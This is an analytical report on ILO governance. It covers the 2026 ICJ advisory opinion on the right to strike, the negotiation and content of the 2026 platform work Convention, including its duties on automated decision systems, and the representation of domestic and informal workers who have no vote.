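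The Court held by ten votes to four that Convention No. 87 protects the right to strike. It followed the usual rules for interpreting treaties. Judges start from the ordinary meaning of the words, read in context and in light of the treaty's purpose. They also consider later practice that shows agreement among the parties, and other relevant rules of international law. They can then use drafting records and similar material to confirm the result.

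The majority began with three articles of the Convention. Workers may form organisations of their own choosing (article 2), those organisations may organise their activities (article 3), and their purpose is to further and defend workers' interests (article 10). A strike is an activity with that purpose. The Convention makes exceptions for the armed forces and the police and requires organisations to obey national law, but nothing in it excludes strikes.

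The International Court of Justice's finding on later practice favored the employers' side. A significant majority of the states that had ratified the Convention accepted the experts' reading, but several had openly opposed it, so the Court found no agreement among the parties. In making this finding, it considered only what states had said and done. The employers had objected for more than thirty years, but their objections could not show what the parties had agreed, because employers vote on Conventions without being parties to them.

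Some participants also argued that drafting records should carry more weight for ILO treaties than for ordinary treaties, because governments, employers and workers write ILO treaties together. The Court refused to give the records any special weight. Employers and workers can thus negotiate and vote on a treaty without gaining any special claim to decide what it means later. *Can the ILO Interpret Differently?* (Gupta, 2026) discusses whether ILO treaties need their own rules of interpretation.

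The majority then turned to two United Nations human rights treaties of 1966. The Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights expressly protects the right to strike, and all but eight of the states that have ratified Convention No. 87 belong to it. The Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects freedom of association, and for more than 25 years the committee that monitors it has taken this to include strikes. Only four parties to Convention No. 87 (the Comoros, Cuba, Kiribati and Saint Lucia) belong to neither Covenant. The Court examined each and concluded that all four seemed to accept the right, relying in Saint Lucia's case on the absence of any recorded objection.

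The Court's reasoning is weakest where it used other treaties to help establish a "common understanding" among the parties, because it had just found the same parties too divided to have agreed through their practice. In *The Right Result, the Wrong Reasoning?*, Pradhan (2026) accepts the outcome but questions how the Court dealt with the consent of states.

The majority found the drafting records inconclusive. In 1948 the International Labour Office had agreed with several governments that the draft concerned "only … the freedom of association and not … the right to strike". But the questionnaire behind that comment had covered only strikes by public officials, and most governments had addressed only that issue in their answers. The Court found more support for a right to strike in regional treaties from Africa, the Arab world, Europe and the Americas. It also gave "great weight" to the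 ILO's supervisory bodies, but said it did not have to follow them.

Judges Tomka, Abraham, Xue and Hmoud dissented. Tomka argued that Convention No. 87, read with its drafting history, does not include a right to strike. Abraham regarded striking and associating as distinct rights, which the 1966 Covenant lists separately, and thought the drafters had deliberately left strikes out of the Convention. Xue and Hmoud objected that the majority had relied too heavily on the supervisory bodies and human rights treaties, and so had gone beyond interpreting the Convention.

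Abraham's use of the Covenant is a good answer to the majority's. The same article can suggest either that strikes belong with freedom of association or that negotiators name strikes when they mean to protect them. But different negotiators wrote the Covenant almost two decades later, so it is poor evidence of what the 1948 drafters intended.

### What happened next

The ITUC welcomed the opinion the day after the Court delivered it, saying that it restored legal certainty and the credibility of the supervisory system (ITUC, 2026). Unions also began to use the opinion at home. In *Canada’s unions helped secure a historic ICJ ruling* (2026), the Canadian Labour Congress celebrated the ruling and warned Canada's government not to weaken the country's Labour Code. Novitz and Hendy (2026), in *‘Workers do not Form Organizations to Play Cards’*, examined what the opinion means for Britain.

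Advisory opinions are not normally binding. But article 37 of the ILO Constitution sends disputes over interpretation to the Court "for decision", and the Governing Body emphasised those words in its resolution, so the ILO could hardly continue to treat the question as open.

The Court expressly declined to define the right's content or the conditions for using it, so how far the right extends is still unsettled. A government that bans strikes in hospitals, for instance, cannot learn from the opinion whether its ban is too broad. In *Employers Persist in Advocating for Social Dialogue*, the IOE had already committed itself to seeking a settlement at the Conference whatever the judges decided, and had complained that the referral did nothing about the lack of ILO rules on strikes. Governments and workers on the Governing Body can now decide whether to allow a Conference discussion of a settlement,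 since they promised in 2023 only to consider further action.

Before the Court's opinion, a stalemate suited employers because it left the right to strike in doubt. Now, if the Conference adopts nothing, the experts will keep defining the limits of the right case by case, and the Court has approved their main conclusion. Employers therefore have more reason than before to want a new text, and workers have less. However, employers can still refuse to discuss strikes in the Committee on Standards, and Völkerrechtsblog's *Workers of the World Unite and Strike* doubts that either group will welcome the opinion as a clarification of the supervisory bodies' authority.

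### Stalling or a fair objection?

The best evidence that employers were stalling comes from their own arguments. In 2013 they told the Conference that the ILO Constitution gave the International Court of Justice, not the experts, the authority to interpret Conventions. Ten years later they opposed referring the dispute to the Court, arguing that the people affected by a rule on strikes should negotiate it. But they proposed to negotiate it in the Conference, where they could help block any text they disliked.

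The employers' legal objection was nevertheless serious enough to entitle them to a court hearing. Four of the fourteen judges agreed with it, and the majority conceded that the Convention does not mention strikes, that its drafting history is inconclusive and that the parties' later practice shows no agreement. The experts had taken from 1959 to 1992 to reach a firm view.

That does not excuse the employers' conduct in 2012. They could have let the committee discuss the disputed cases and recorded their disagreement, without holding up cases about other Conventions. They chose the more damaging course because the custom of consensus allowed it, as a comparison with the voting rules shows.

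| Decision | Employers' voting strength | What the rules required | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of cases, 2012 | One third | Simple majority | The groups did not agree, and the committee examined no cases |
| Conclusions on strikes since 2012 | One third | Simple majority | The committee has left the subject out |
| Referral to the Court, 2023 | 14 of 56 votes | Simple majority | The Governing Body voted, and the employers lost |
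| A new standard on strikes for 2024 | 14 of 56 votes | Simple majority to put it on the agenda | The Governing Body declined |

The employers did not have enough votes to secure any of these results alone. They got their way in the Committee on Standards because nobody was willing to outvote them, and they lost in the Governing Body once the workers and enough governments were willing to do so. This matters when deciding whether an AI agency should keep inspection separate from rule-making, because a private group with a minority of the votes can hold up inspections if everyone expects decisions to have its agreement.

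Governments share responsibility for the delay. Almost fourteen years passed between the breakdown and the opinion, and for more than eleven the ILO was still trying to settle the matter internally. With all 56 members voting, the workers needed only 15 governments to vote with them to send the question to the Court. Many governments preferred to keep talking, as in early 2023, and some must have been glad of a rule that kept their own strike laws out of public discussion.

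The dispute seems to have done limited damage outside the ILO, since regional courts kept using its committees' work after 2012. The International Court of Justice gives several examples. In 2021 the Inter-American Court of Human Rights twice cited the Committee on Freedom of Association's reading of Convention No. 87, and in December 2023 the European Court of Human Rights took account of the ILO's interpretation of the Convention in a German case. Workers in countries whose courts ignore the ILO had more to lose, because the yearly questioning of their government in Geneva may be the only hearing they get.

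## The 2026 Convention on platform work: technology companies under a three-party vote

The International Labour Conference opened on 1 June 2026, eleven days after the Court's opinion on strikes. Its hardest task was to finish Convention No. 193, a treaty on digital labour platforms, which are companies that assign taxi rides, deliveries, cleaning or data labelling through an app. The World Bank estimates that between 154 million and 435 million people work this way, Le Poidevin reported for Reuters. The convention is the closest the ILO has come to testing how technology companies fare when employers vote on rules for those companies' software.

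### Two years of negotiation

The Governing Body decided in March 2023 to write a standard. The Conference held the first of its two discussions in June 2025 and covered little of the text. CICOPA counted 26 committee sittings, after which 67 paragraphs of the draft were still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. The World Employment Confederation's *International Labour Conference 2025* (2025), written for its members, which are temporary-work agencies and other employment firms, estimated that the discussion covered about 15 per cent of the text.

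Delegates spent much of that session on definitions and on whether the result should be binding. The Employers' Group argued that the ILO should guide national laws rather than write them, but the committee chose a Convention with a Recommendation by 1,480 weighted votes to 1,064. If all three groups voted at full strength, each had 848 votes. The workers probably all voted for the proposal and the employers all against, in which case governments split 632 to 216, giving the employers about half of the 424 government votes they needed to defeat it.

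In the plenary, however, a Convention needs two-thirds of the votes. If a quarter of the governments had again voted with a united Employers' Group, the Convention would have failed, so the workers had good reason to look for a deal.

In the second week of June 2026, the spokespersons of the Employers' and Workers' Groups negotiated the most disputed articles behind closed doors, with the committee's chair, Colin Jordan, the labour minister of Barbados, present. According to De Stefano (2026), in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, these talks produced the articles on responsible use of automated systems, on explaining and reviewing automated decisions, and on suspending accounts. They also settled what the treaty requires on pay for the self-employed and which country's law should apply. De Stefano, a law professor in Toronto, assisted the Workers' Group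 in the negotiations and had written a model convention for the International Trade Union Confederation.

Governments resented being left out. On 11 June the EU, speaking for its member states and Norway, complained that employers and workers had presented them with a "fait accompli" and said that this must not set a precedent. The two private groups together hold two-thirds of the committee's votes, so they can pass any text they agree on without the support of a single government. Governments could still have voted the deal down in the plenary, but that would have left them without a Convention after more than three years' work.

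The closed talks may also make it harder for judges to settle any future dispute like the one over strikes. De Stefano points out that governments had few chances to put their understanding of these articles on record. Judges would therefore have little besides the wording to rely on.

The committee did not finish the Recommendation, which was to give detailed guidance on applying the treaty. Human Rights Watch (2026) blamed a lack of time, while the World Employment Confederation blamed the controversy in *ILO Reaches Compromise on Digital Platform Work* (2026). The EU asked the Governing Body to take the matter up again as soon as possible.

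### Who voted against it

The Conference adopted the Convention on 12 June by 406 votes to 8, with 36 abstentions. These figures count delegates, although *ILO Adopts a Convention Governing Platform Workers*, by MacDonald, Wijekoon and Congiu of the employers' law firm Littler, says that eight countries voted no. RIPESS (2026), a network that promotes cooperatives and similar enterprises, names two governments that voted against, the United States and New Zealand, and eleven that abstained: Argentina, Bangladesh, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, India, Libya, Panama, Paraguay, Russia and the United Kingdom.

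RIPESS reported that the German government abstained, but Le Poidevin reported that it voted in favour. Le Poidevin's account seems more likely, because the EU had welcomed the planned adoption the day before on behalf of all its members. RIPESS may have mistaken a German employer's abstention for the government's.

Each government has two votes. Together, governments cast at most 4 of the 8 votes against and at most 22 of the 36 abstentions, or 20 if Germany voted yes. Employers or workers must have cast the rest, which is at least 4 votes against and 14 abstentions. Worker delegates hardly ever oppose a Convention, so employers probably cast most of these.

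Most employers evidently accepted the deal. The table gives an estimate of what would have happened if they had not, assuming that employers were a quarter of the 450 participating delegates (about 112), that all the private opposition came from employers, and that RIPESS's list is right.

| Who votes against | For | Against | Share in favour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual vote | 406 | 8 | 98% | Adopted |
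| All employers and the two opposing governments | 312 | 116 | 73% | Adopted |
| The same, plus the eleven governments that abstained | 312 | 138 | 69% | Adopted |
| The same, plus seven more governments | 298 | 152 | 66% | Defeated |

By the day of the vote, the employers could not have blocked the Convention without winning over governments that supported it. Their influence was greatest earlier, when nobody knew how many governments would insist on a weaker text.

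### How platform companies took part

No platform company had its own seat at the 2026 Conference. Chambers' *Shaping the future of work*, by a lawyer in the British employers' delegation, describes how employers worked there. The four-person delegation supported the Confederation of British Industry and worked on amendments with employers from other countries, while the Employers' Group's spokesperson argued for the whole group in committee. Employer delegates also lobbied their own governments about wording they thought would harm national policy or the economy. The British government abstained, but there is no evidence that the lobbying was the reason.

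The US Council for International Business did similar work for American companies. RIPESS, a critic, says the council defends the technology industry's operations at home and abroad. A platform could also lobby governments directly or have a federation take one of the platform's managers to Geneva as an adviser.

Because technology companies worked through federations, they shared the employers' votes with companies that wanted different rules. The World Employment Confederation welcomed the article on classifying workers correctly. An employment agency that pays the costs of employing people is at a disadvantage against an app that treats the same people as independent contractors. The confederation also wanted a ban on charging job seekers fees, but did not get one. CICOPA, which represented cooperatives and had no vote, likewise asked for fair competition between different kinds of platform.

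The ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) gives platforms a separate role in consultations on one question. Article 2 lets a state exclude limited categories of platforms or workers where "special problems of a substantial nature" arise. The state must first consult the general employers' and workers' organisations and, where they exist, organisations that represent platforms and platform workers. For the rest of the treaty, Article 24 requires consultation only with the most representative organisations of employers and workers.

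### What the employers won and lost

Before the first discussion, the German employers' federation BDA (2025) accepted that freedom of association and the bans on forced labour, child labour and discrimination also protect the self-employed. But it argued that collective bargaining and workplace safety rules make no sense without an employment contract. The table compares employers' aims, including BDA's, with the outcome.

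| Subject | What employers wanted | What the Convention provides |
|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Guidance for national law | A binding treaty, so far without a Recommendation |
| Bargaining and safety | Rules for employees only | Protection for all platform workers, though states may adapt safety duties to employment status |
| Classification | Respect for existing national law | Correct classification based mainly on the facts, with no presumption of employment |
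| Minimum wage | None for the self-employed | A guarantee for employees, and a duty on states to consider extending it |
| Automated systems | More flexible, less prescriptive rules | Duties to disclose, explain and review, with protection for trade secrets |
| Later changes | No provision for frequent revision | Revision only through a new Convention |

Employers lost most clearly on scope. The Convention applies to all digital labour platforms and all their workers, in the formal or informal economy, unless an article provides otherwise. A platform is any company that uses automated decision-making to organise or "facilitate" paid work for a customer, online or in a particular place. De Stefano thinks this excludes job boards and classified advertisements, since they do not structure the work. The EU likewise understood the definition to cover only companies with a material role in organising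 work.

They did much better on classification and pay, which matter more to a platform's costs. Article 9 tells states to classify workers mainly by how they actually work and get paid. A driver who is self-employed on those facts stays self-employed and has no guaranteed minimum wage. Le Poidevin's claim that platforms could no longer classify workers as independent contractors to avoid minimum wages and other obligations therefore overstates the text. After the vote, the US Council for International Business called it "a great achievement" that national classification laws could stand.

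De Stefano argues that Article 9 leaves states free to presume that a platform worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. The European Union's 2024 directive on platform work obliges member states to create such a presumption. Companies also lobbied hard over that directive but had no votes on it. The difference is some evidence, but not proof, that the employers' votes in Geneva helped companies. The ILO was writing for 187 countries with very different labour laws, and the EU itself praised the Convention's flexibility on classification. According to Human Rights Watch, a small number of governments had also pressed for less prescriptive rules.

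The employers' success in resisting provisions for frequent revision has attracted less attention. Lorenzo Riboni, the American government's representative, opposed a prescriptive binding treaty because the platform economy was changing fast and rigid rules would hinder innovation. Frequent revision would have been one way to keep the rules up to date, but the employers wanted general principles instead, which they considered easier to adapt to national conditions. A state that ratifies the Convention cannot leave until ten years after it first comes into force, and a revised version would bind only the states that ratify it.

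### What platforms must disclose, explain and review

Article 13 requires a ratifying state to make platforms tell workers, before they start and whatever their employment status, about any automated systems that monitor or evaluate their work or generate decisions about it. Platforms must also tell them how far these systems affect their working conditions or access to work. The same information must go to workers' representatives or representative organisations and, where they exist, organisations of platform workers. The article does not require a platform to publish its code or the weight it gives to each factor, and it does not mention giving new notice when the system changes.

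Under Article 14, states must take appropriate measures to ensure that platforms use automated systems responsibly, consistent with the ILO's fundamental rights. De Stefano calls this "decent work by design", by analogy with the data protection rule that engineers should build privacy into a system from the start. He also infers a duty to promote collective bargaining over how algorithms set pay, shifts and discipline, but the article's wording is general enough for employers to dispute this.

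Article 15 gives workers rights after an automated system generates a decision, but only if they ask. The platform must respond without unreasonable delay. States may consider employment status when applying the article.

| Automated decision | Written explanation | Review |
|---|---|---|
| An app offers a driver far fewer trips | Yes, if the decision is significant | Not on the list |
| A platform withholds money it owes | Only if the decision also affects working arrangements and access to work | Yes, "as appropriate" |
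| A platform suspends or closes an account | Yes, if the decision is significant | Yes, "as appropriate" |
| A platform ends the working relationship | Yes, if the decision is significant | Yes, "as appropriate" |

Losing most trips can cost a driver as much as a suspension, but only the suspension clearly brings a right to review. De Stefano argues that hiding a worker from customers or cutting off tasks can count as suspending the account. He makes this argument about Article 17, which prohibits suspensions on discriminatory or otherwise unlawful grounds. If courts read Article 15 the same way, they could require a review in the driver's case.

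The Convention requires "appropriate human involvement" in both explanations and reviews, but does not use the phrase "human review". The EU and De Stefano take the requirement to mean that a person must take part in the review, and De Stefano adds that the person must be able to examine the facts and reverse the decision. A platform might argue that having an employee approve a hundred appeals an hour is enough. Neither the article nor the unfinished Recommendation settles whether it is, so national laws and courts will have to decide.

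States must also protect platforms' "commercially sensitive information" when they apply the Convention. Companies will probably cite this clause when workers ask how an algorithm ranks them. De Stefano argues that the clause cannot justify withholding information that workers or labour inspectors need to use their rights, and notes that Mexico's government made this point in the negotiations.

These duties apply to companies only through the states that ratify the Convention, and only to platforms operating in those states. They do not cover conventional employers, so workers under comparable automated control may have different safeguards, as Wolters Kluwer's *Same Algorithm, Different Rights?* points out. A warehouse could rank and dismiss its staff with the same software as a delivery app, and the Convention would not require it to explain its decisions to them.

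The articles also impose no duties on the company that develops the software. If an AI developer sells a scheduling system to a delivery platform, the platform must provide the disclosure and the review to workers. The treaty covers online work, so it touches AI development more directly where people label data or moderate content through a platform. Even there, the duties on automated systems concern how the platform manages those workers, not the AI model they help train.

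Even so, MacDonald and his co-authors report that the parties heavily contested these articles. One objection was that the ILO's mandate is to regulate labour, not technology. The answer is that software now does much of what a supervisor used to do, such as assigning tasks, checking performance and dismissing people. The Conference accepted this argument for platforms but did not extend it to other employers.

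### Reactions and ratification

Monica Tepfer of the ITUC, interviewed in FES's *Right to a human decision*, called the Convention "unquestionably a victory" for workers and unions, though also the beginning of a longer process. The World Employment Confederation's president was "reasonably satisfied". Lena Simet of Human Rights Watch called the Convention a minimum standard and asked governments to close the gaps for people whom platforms wrongly treat as self-employed. Privacy International welcomed the rules on transparency and personal data. RIPESS was pleased with the new rights but objected that the treaty leaves the platforms' business model and ownership unchanged.

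Hiriyur (2026), a Workers' Group delegate, argues in *Why ILO's New Convention On Platform Work Falls Short On Gender Inclusion* that the text largely omits specific protection for women. Hiriyur writes that much of the discussion of platform work focuses on ride-hailing and delivery, which men dominate. Women more often do platform work in private homes, as cleaners or beauticians, where they are vulnerable to harassment. The Convention protects all platform workers against violence and harassment, including by customers, but it mentions women only once, in an article explaining that masculine wording includes them.

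No state appears to have ratified the Convention by early December 2026. Germany's government told parliament it would examine whether the country could ratify, according to a Bundestag paper, and the EU promised to analyse carefully what its members would have to change. In Mauritius, union leaders met the labour minister on 7 September to press for ratification, as BWI's *Mauritius* reports. MacDonald and his co-authors expect dozens of countries to ratify, but not the United States. The Convention takes effect a year after the second ratification, so it cannot come into force before December 2027 unless two states have already ratified.

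De Stefano wrote the ILO's first paper on platform work in 2016. The Governing Body requested an experts' meeting in March 2021 and chose to pursue a standard in March 2023. The ILO adopted the Convention in June 2026, three years and three months after that choice. Delegates spent only about four weeks of that time negotiating in committee. The rest went on questionnaires, reports, drafting and waiting for the next June, which is a slow timetable for rules on AI models that can change within months.

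### The ILO's other work on AI

The ILO's other recent work on AI also deals with AI's effects on jobs and workplaces. On 17 April 2026, after five days of talks, government, employer and worker representatives from 54 countries adopted conclusions on AI in manufacturing, which employs almost 500 million people. The ILO described them as its first three-party conclusions on the subject. They recommend training, safe working conditions, help for companies that want to use AI productively, and negotiation between employers and workers over the changes. The conclusions are guidance, which states cannot ratify. The next step was for the Governing Body to approve their distribution in November.

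Director-General Houngbo's report to the June Conference, *A Moment of Choice*, covered a wider subject but had no more legal force. According to Digital Watch's *ILO chief calls for human-centred AI governance at labour conference*, the report set out an agenda on rights, jobs and skills, social protection, and dialogue between employers and workers. Houngbo argued that workers should share in the productivity gains from AI through higher wages and stronger protection. Neither document sets rules for how developers train, test or release AI models.

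Employers tried to keep AI out of at least one other negotiation that month. In the Conference's committee on gender equality, workers wanted the conclusions to mention gender bias in AI systems. IndustriALL reports that employers argued that the subject belonged only in the discussion on platforms, but the treaty from that discussion does not mention it. The workers kept the mention in the committee's conclusions, which are not binding.

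## Groups without a vote: domestic workers, informal workers and campaign organisations

When the Conference adopted the platform Convention, the worker delegates voted on behalf of drivers and couriers, many of whom belong to no union. Critics of tripartism have long objected that each country has one seat for its organised employers and one for its organised workers, while a labour treaty affects many people who belong to neither group.

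Labour law and social insurance do not effectively cover informal workers' jobs. These workers make up 60 per cent of workers worldwide and up to 90 per cent in the Global South, according to the Ford Foundation, which supports their organisations. Unions normally represent only people in formal jobs, according to *A reform agenda for the ILO* in the magazine Development and Cooperation, and in developing countries many of those jobs are in or close to the public sector. The magazine puts informal employment in India at about 90 per cent. If unions there organised every formal employee and nobody else, India's worker delegate would represent about a tenth of the workforce.

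Informal workers and formal unions can have different interests. A street vendor may want a licence and protection from the police, while a union of shop workers may prefer fewer vendors outside the shop. The Ford Foundation points out that formal unions often speak for informal workers in three-party talks and can dilute their demands. The ILO's *Record vote on the Transition from the Informal to the Formal Economy* (2015) shows that the Conference adopted a Recommendation on moving workers into the formal economy by 484 votes to 1, with 5 abstentions. The result is good evidence that governments, business federations and unions agreed with one another, but weak evidence of what street vendors wanted.

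Domestic workers fit the two seats especially badly. Global Issues' *Four in five domestic workers lack formal job protections, UN finds* (2026) reports new ILO estimates that there were about 80 million domestic workers in 2025, more than three-quarters of them women, and that 66.5 million worked informally. Domestic workers earned on average 53 per cent of other employees' monthly wages. They usually work alone in private homes, where unions find it hard to recruit them. Their employers are households, which seldom join business federations.

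### Taking part without a vote

After the Second World War the ILO created an observer status for international non-governmental organisations (NGOs). Louis distinguishes three kinds: general, regional and listed. General consultative status is for organisations with an interest in most of the ILO's work. The worldwide federations of unions and employers and the International Cooperative Alliance have it. Regional status is similar but covers one part of the world. Most campaign organisations can only apply for the third kind, a place on the ILO's special list, and then ask for an invitation to a meeting that concerns them.

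Observers receive documents and can follow the negotiations. To speak in a committee, they need permission from its chair, who needs the agreement of the two vice-chairs, one an employer and one a worker. An NGO that wants to criticise employers therefore needs an employer's consent to speak. Louis found that during the negotiations on domestic work, committee members strictly limited NGOs' speaking time and occasionally reprimanded NGO representatives for applauding or booing amendments.

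An organisation can take a more direct part in decisions by placing someone in a national delegation as an adviser. Advisers can attend their group's private meetings, and the group can make them voting members of a committee. In 2011 about a dozen delegations, including those of Belgium, Brazil and Britain, brought people from associations that specialised in domestic work.

A union federation usually decides whether to include a domestic worker among the advisers on the workers' side, and the government pays for the trip. The British Trades Union Congress (TUC) sent four people in 2011, one fewer than before, partly because the ministry had cut its budget. According to the TUC's report on that year's Conference, *ILO* (2011), one of the four was Marissa Begonia of Justice for Domestic Workers, a group linked to the union Unite.

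### The campaign for a domestic workers' treaty

The ILO first took up domestic work in 1965, but the campaign that produced a treaty began much later. In November 2006 the Dutch union federation FNV and an NGO called IRENE held a conference in Amsterdam with help from other organisations, including WIEGO, a research and advocacy network for women in informal work. According to WIEGO's history of the campaign, the IUF, the global union federation for food, farm and hotel workers, took the lead in 2007 and set up the International Domestic Workers Network with WIEGO.

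The IUF gave the network access to the Workers' Group, and WIEGO supplied research, translation and help with the press. In March 2008 the Governing Body put domestic work on the Conference agenda for 2010. The network then held workshops in Africa, Asia and Latin America to collect demands, and in June 2009 domestic workers went to the Conference to prepare for the 2010 negotiations.

The 2010 committee began with 85 government, 32 employer and 64 worker members, according to the ILO's *Report of the Committee on Domestic Workers* (2010). Their votes were weighted, as usual, to give the three groups equal strength. The employers proposed only a Recommendation, but a large majority chose the workers' proposal of a Convention, which is a treaty, with a Recommendation.

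IUF's *ILO adopts Domestic Workers Convention* accuses the employers of constantly using procedural tactics to block discussion that year. The employers had a new spokesperson in 2011, and the mood improved. The committee worked through 263 proposed amendments in 17 sittings. Begonia led the TUC's work on the subject, and Jenny Moss of Kalayaan, a London charity for migrant domestic workers, helped in the second week.

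Delegates argued most over standby time, when a worker is not busy but must stay available, perhaps to a child or an elderly person at night. The workers and most governments wanted it to count as working time. Delegates also disagreed about normal working hours and a weekly rest of at least 24 hours. According to Capdevila (2011), in the Inter Press Service report *LABOUR*, the agreed text gave workers rights to overtime pay, weekly rest and paid leave, and barred employers from making them stay in the house during rest days or holidays. It also required states to plan for labour inspection, including the conditions under which an inspector may enter a private home.

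It is hard to establish how much of this came from the domestic workers themselves. Louis writes that NGOs seem to have had considerable influence on the Convention but did not radically change the balance of power in the negotiations. Delegates told Louis that NGOs had drawn attention to subjects outside the usual priorities of unions and employers. Both of Louis's judgments can be true, because this attention mattered most before the bargaining began. By June 2011 the Workers' Group broadly supported the draft and wanted mainly to defend it. Domestic workers had probably achieved more by then, in getting the subject onto the agenda and shaping the unions' demands, than they could by lobbying in the final fortnight.

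National laws also helped them. Martin Oelz, an ILO legal specialist, told Capdevila that many negotiators had not at first regarded domestic employment as work. He said the ILO could rely on the experience of countries such as South Africa, which had begun to legislate on domestic employment soon after apartheid ended.

### The vote of June 2011

On 15 June Myrtle Witbooi, the network's president, addressed the whole Conference. The next day the delegates adopted the Convention by 396 votes to 16, with 63 abstentions.

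Fifteen employers and the government of Swaziland voted against. Capdevila lists eight governments that abstained: Britain, the Czech Republic, El Salvador, Malaysia, Panama, Singapore, Sudan and Thailand. The only worker delegate to abstain was Egypt's. The table's other figures are estimates that assume each abstaining government used both its votes and that employers and workers each made up a quarter of the 475 delegates who took part.

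| Group | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governments | about 220 | 1 | 16 |
| Employers | about 58 | 15 | 46 |
| Workers | about 118 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 396 | 16 | 63 |

On these figures, about half of the employers voted for the treaty, which is consistent with an LSE blog post that says many did. The TUC counted nine abstaining governments instead of eight. If the TUC is right, two of the 46 abstentions attributed to employers were cast by a government.

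The Convention would have passed even against much stronger opposition. If all 119 or so employers had voted no, the vote would have been 338 to 120, or 74 per cent in favour. If the eight abstaining governments had also voted no, it would still have passed with 71 per cent.

Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and the six members of the Gulf Cooperation Council, including Saudi Arabia, opposed a binding treaty during the negotiations but eventually voted for it, a change that Human Rights Watch (2011) also noted. If these nine governments had also cast their 18 votes against it, the count would have been 320 to 154, four votes above the two-thirds majority.

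A yes vote did not oblige any of these governments to ratify, as the TUC also told the British government. Britain still abstained, arguing that extending safety law to private homes would "criminalise the elderly". The Confederation of British Industry (CBI) voted against, mainly over pay for on-call time and the weekly day of rest. It had sent nobody to take part in the committee, although its Governing Body member attended some of the sittings.

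### Ratifications and results

Forty countries, or 21 per cent of the ILO's members, had ratified the Convention by October 2026. Angola and Côte d'Ivoire ratified it in 2025, according to the Global Fairness Initiative's *Fairness Quarterly Quiz* (2026). This is an ordinary record for a fifteen-year-old treaty, judging by Boockmann's estimates for earlier Conventions.

Ratification is particularly low in Asia and the Arab states. About half of the world's domestic workers live in Asia and the Pacific, and almost all those in the Arab states work informally. A treaty can still help in countries that have not ratified it. Indonesia passed a domestic workers' law in April 2026 after a 22-year campaign, and the Ford Foundation, which supports such campaigns, gives the Convention part of the credit.

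More than half of the countries with comparable data have reduced informality among domestic workers since 2019, but the gap between their wages and other employees' has widened. More than a third of domestic workers still work at least 49 hours a week.

In November 2026 the ILO and the International Social Security Association held a conference on domestic work in Montevideo. More than 40 leaders of domestic workers' organisations attended, and the domestic workers brought detailed proposals on wages, inspection and recruitment. A proposed roadmap for further action needed the consent of governments, employers and workers, but the three groups did not agree on it. June Barrett, vice-president of the International Domestic Workers Federation (IDWF), said that "tripartism must be a bridge to justice, not a barrier to progress", and the federation's *15 Years After C189* (2026) calls the failure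 to agree "a serious disappointment".

### Relying on another group's vote

Domestic workers won a treaty in 2011 because the Workers' Group shared their goal. Unions could present the treaty as extending rights their own members already had, and those members gave up very little.

The same Conference also showed how people without a vote can lose out when their allies have other priorities. In the Committee on the Application of Standards, employers refused to discuss Colombia or whether Japan owed redress to women it had forced into sexual slavery during the Second World War. According to the TUC, the Workers' Group could either let the committee collapse or accept a list without these two cases. It accepted the list, and so kept cases such as Guatemala and Swaziland. A late compromise gave Colombia a separate session, but Japan was not on the list. The choice was defensible, but unions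 and employers made it, and the women concerned had no vote.

Domestic workers have since come to depend less on others' goodwill by joining the union movement. In 2013 their network became the International Domestic Workers Federation (IDWF), with 48 member organisations and about 300,000 members, according to IDWF's *Yes, we did it! Domestic workers launch an international federation*. The federation joined the Council of Global Unions in 2025. IDWF's *114th International Labour Conference* (2026) describes how the federation spoke in committees and in the plenary during the negotiations on platform work. In *We Care for the World. Who Cares for Us?* (2026), the IDWF still asks for "a meaningful voice" in policy.

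That solution works for people who can organise as workers, but not for an elderly person who needs care at night and would have to pay for the carer's standby time. The British government claimed to speak for such people in 2011, but no organisation of their own had a vote.

### Proposals for a fourth party

Cooperatives complained of their exclusion as early as 1919. People began to use the phrase "tripartism plus" for the idea of including other parts of civil society when Juan Somavía was the ILO's Director-General, from 1998 to 2012. The economist Guy Standing, who worked at the ILO for many years and later popularised the word "precariat" for people in insecure work, has criticised it for being built around regular employees with regular employers.

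Development and Cooperation proposes making both NGOs and cooperatives full constituents, arguing that many NGOs work on social justice and are independent of governments. Cooperatives produce 7 to 14 per cent of national income in many countries, and the magazine thinks they would counterbalance the employers. It also objects that any of the three parties can block discussion of a subject, such as a living wage, by refusing to discuss it. Adding a fourth party would not solve this if discussion still required consensus, because that party could also refuse.

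The effect on formal voting would depend on whether governments kept half the votes. The table compares today's Conference with two ways of adding one civil society delegate for each of the 187 member states, assuming full attendance.

| | Today (2:1:1) | One new delegate (2:1:1:1) | One new delegate and a third for governments (3:1:1:1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total votes | 748 | 935 | 1,122 |
| Votes needed to adopt a Convention | 499 | 624 | 748 |
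| Governments' share | 50% | 40% | 50% |
| Share of each other group | 25% | 20% | 17% |
| Governments and workers together | 561 (enough) | 561 (63 short) | 748 (just enough) |
| Further votes employers need to block a text | 63 | 125 | 188 |

Either scheme would reduce employers' and workers' power to block a Convention by the same amount. Under the 2:1:1:1 rule, workers and governments could also no longer adopt a text over the employers' opposition unless about a third of the civil society delegates joined them. Unions that expect those delegates to be friendly might accept that, but they would be taking a risk, because business-funded think tanks are also NGOs and could side with employers.

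Unions and employers have generally united against giving other groups a vote, while governments have been divided. Unions and employers can together block the change, because amending the ILO Constitution requires two-thirds of the votes cast at the Conference. Governments would need support from employers and workers, who would be voting to reduce their own share of the vote.

Louis found that employers and workers oppose admitting more NGOs partly out of self-interest and partly because they fear newcomers would upset the collective bargaining on which the ILO rests. Some also worry that admitting them would give official standing to forms of work that harm workers. An organisation of day labourers, for example, might try to make day labour more bearable, while a union wants employers to replace it with permanent jobs.

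### Mandate

Opponents mainly argue that NGOs are not representative. A union or a business federation has members who pay dues and can elect and remove its leaders. A charity may know a great deal about the people it helps, but those people usually cannot replace its board if it agrees to a bad compromise in Geneva.

This is a good argument against giving a vote to charities and research groups, but it does not apply to every organisation outside the three groups. Cooperatives have members who elect their boards. The IDWF held a founding congress and has member organisations, so it passes the same test as a union. But it is small, and its 300,000 members in 2013 were less than 1% of the 53 million domestic workers the ILO then counted.

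Large unions have a similar difficulty, because the informal workers they also claim to speak for, unlike their members, cannot remove their leaders. But under a rule dating from the Dutch case of 1922, a government choosing a delegate must at least compare the membership of rival unions. It would have no such figures for most NGOs, so it could more easily choose a friendly one.

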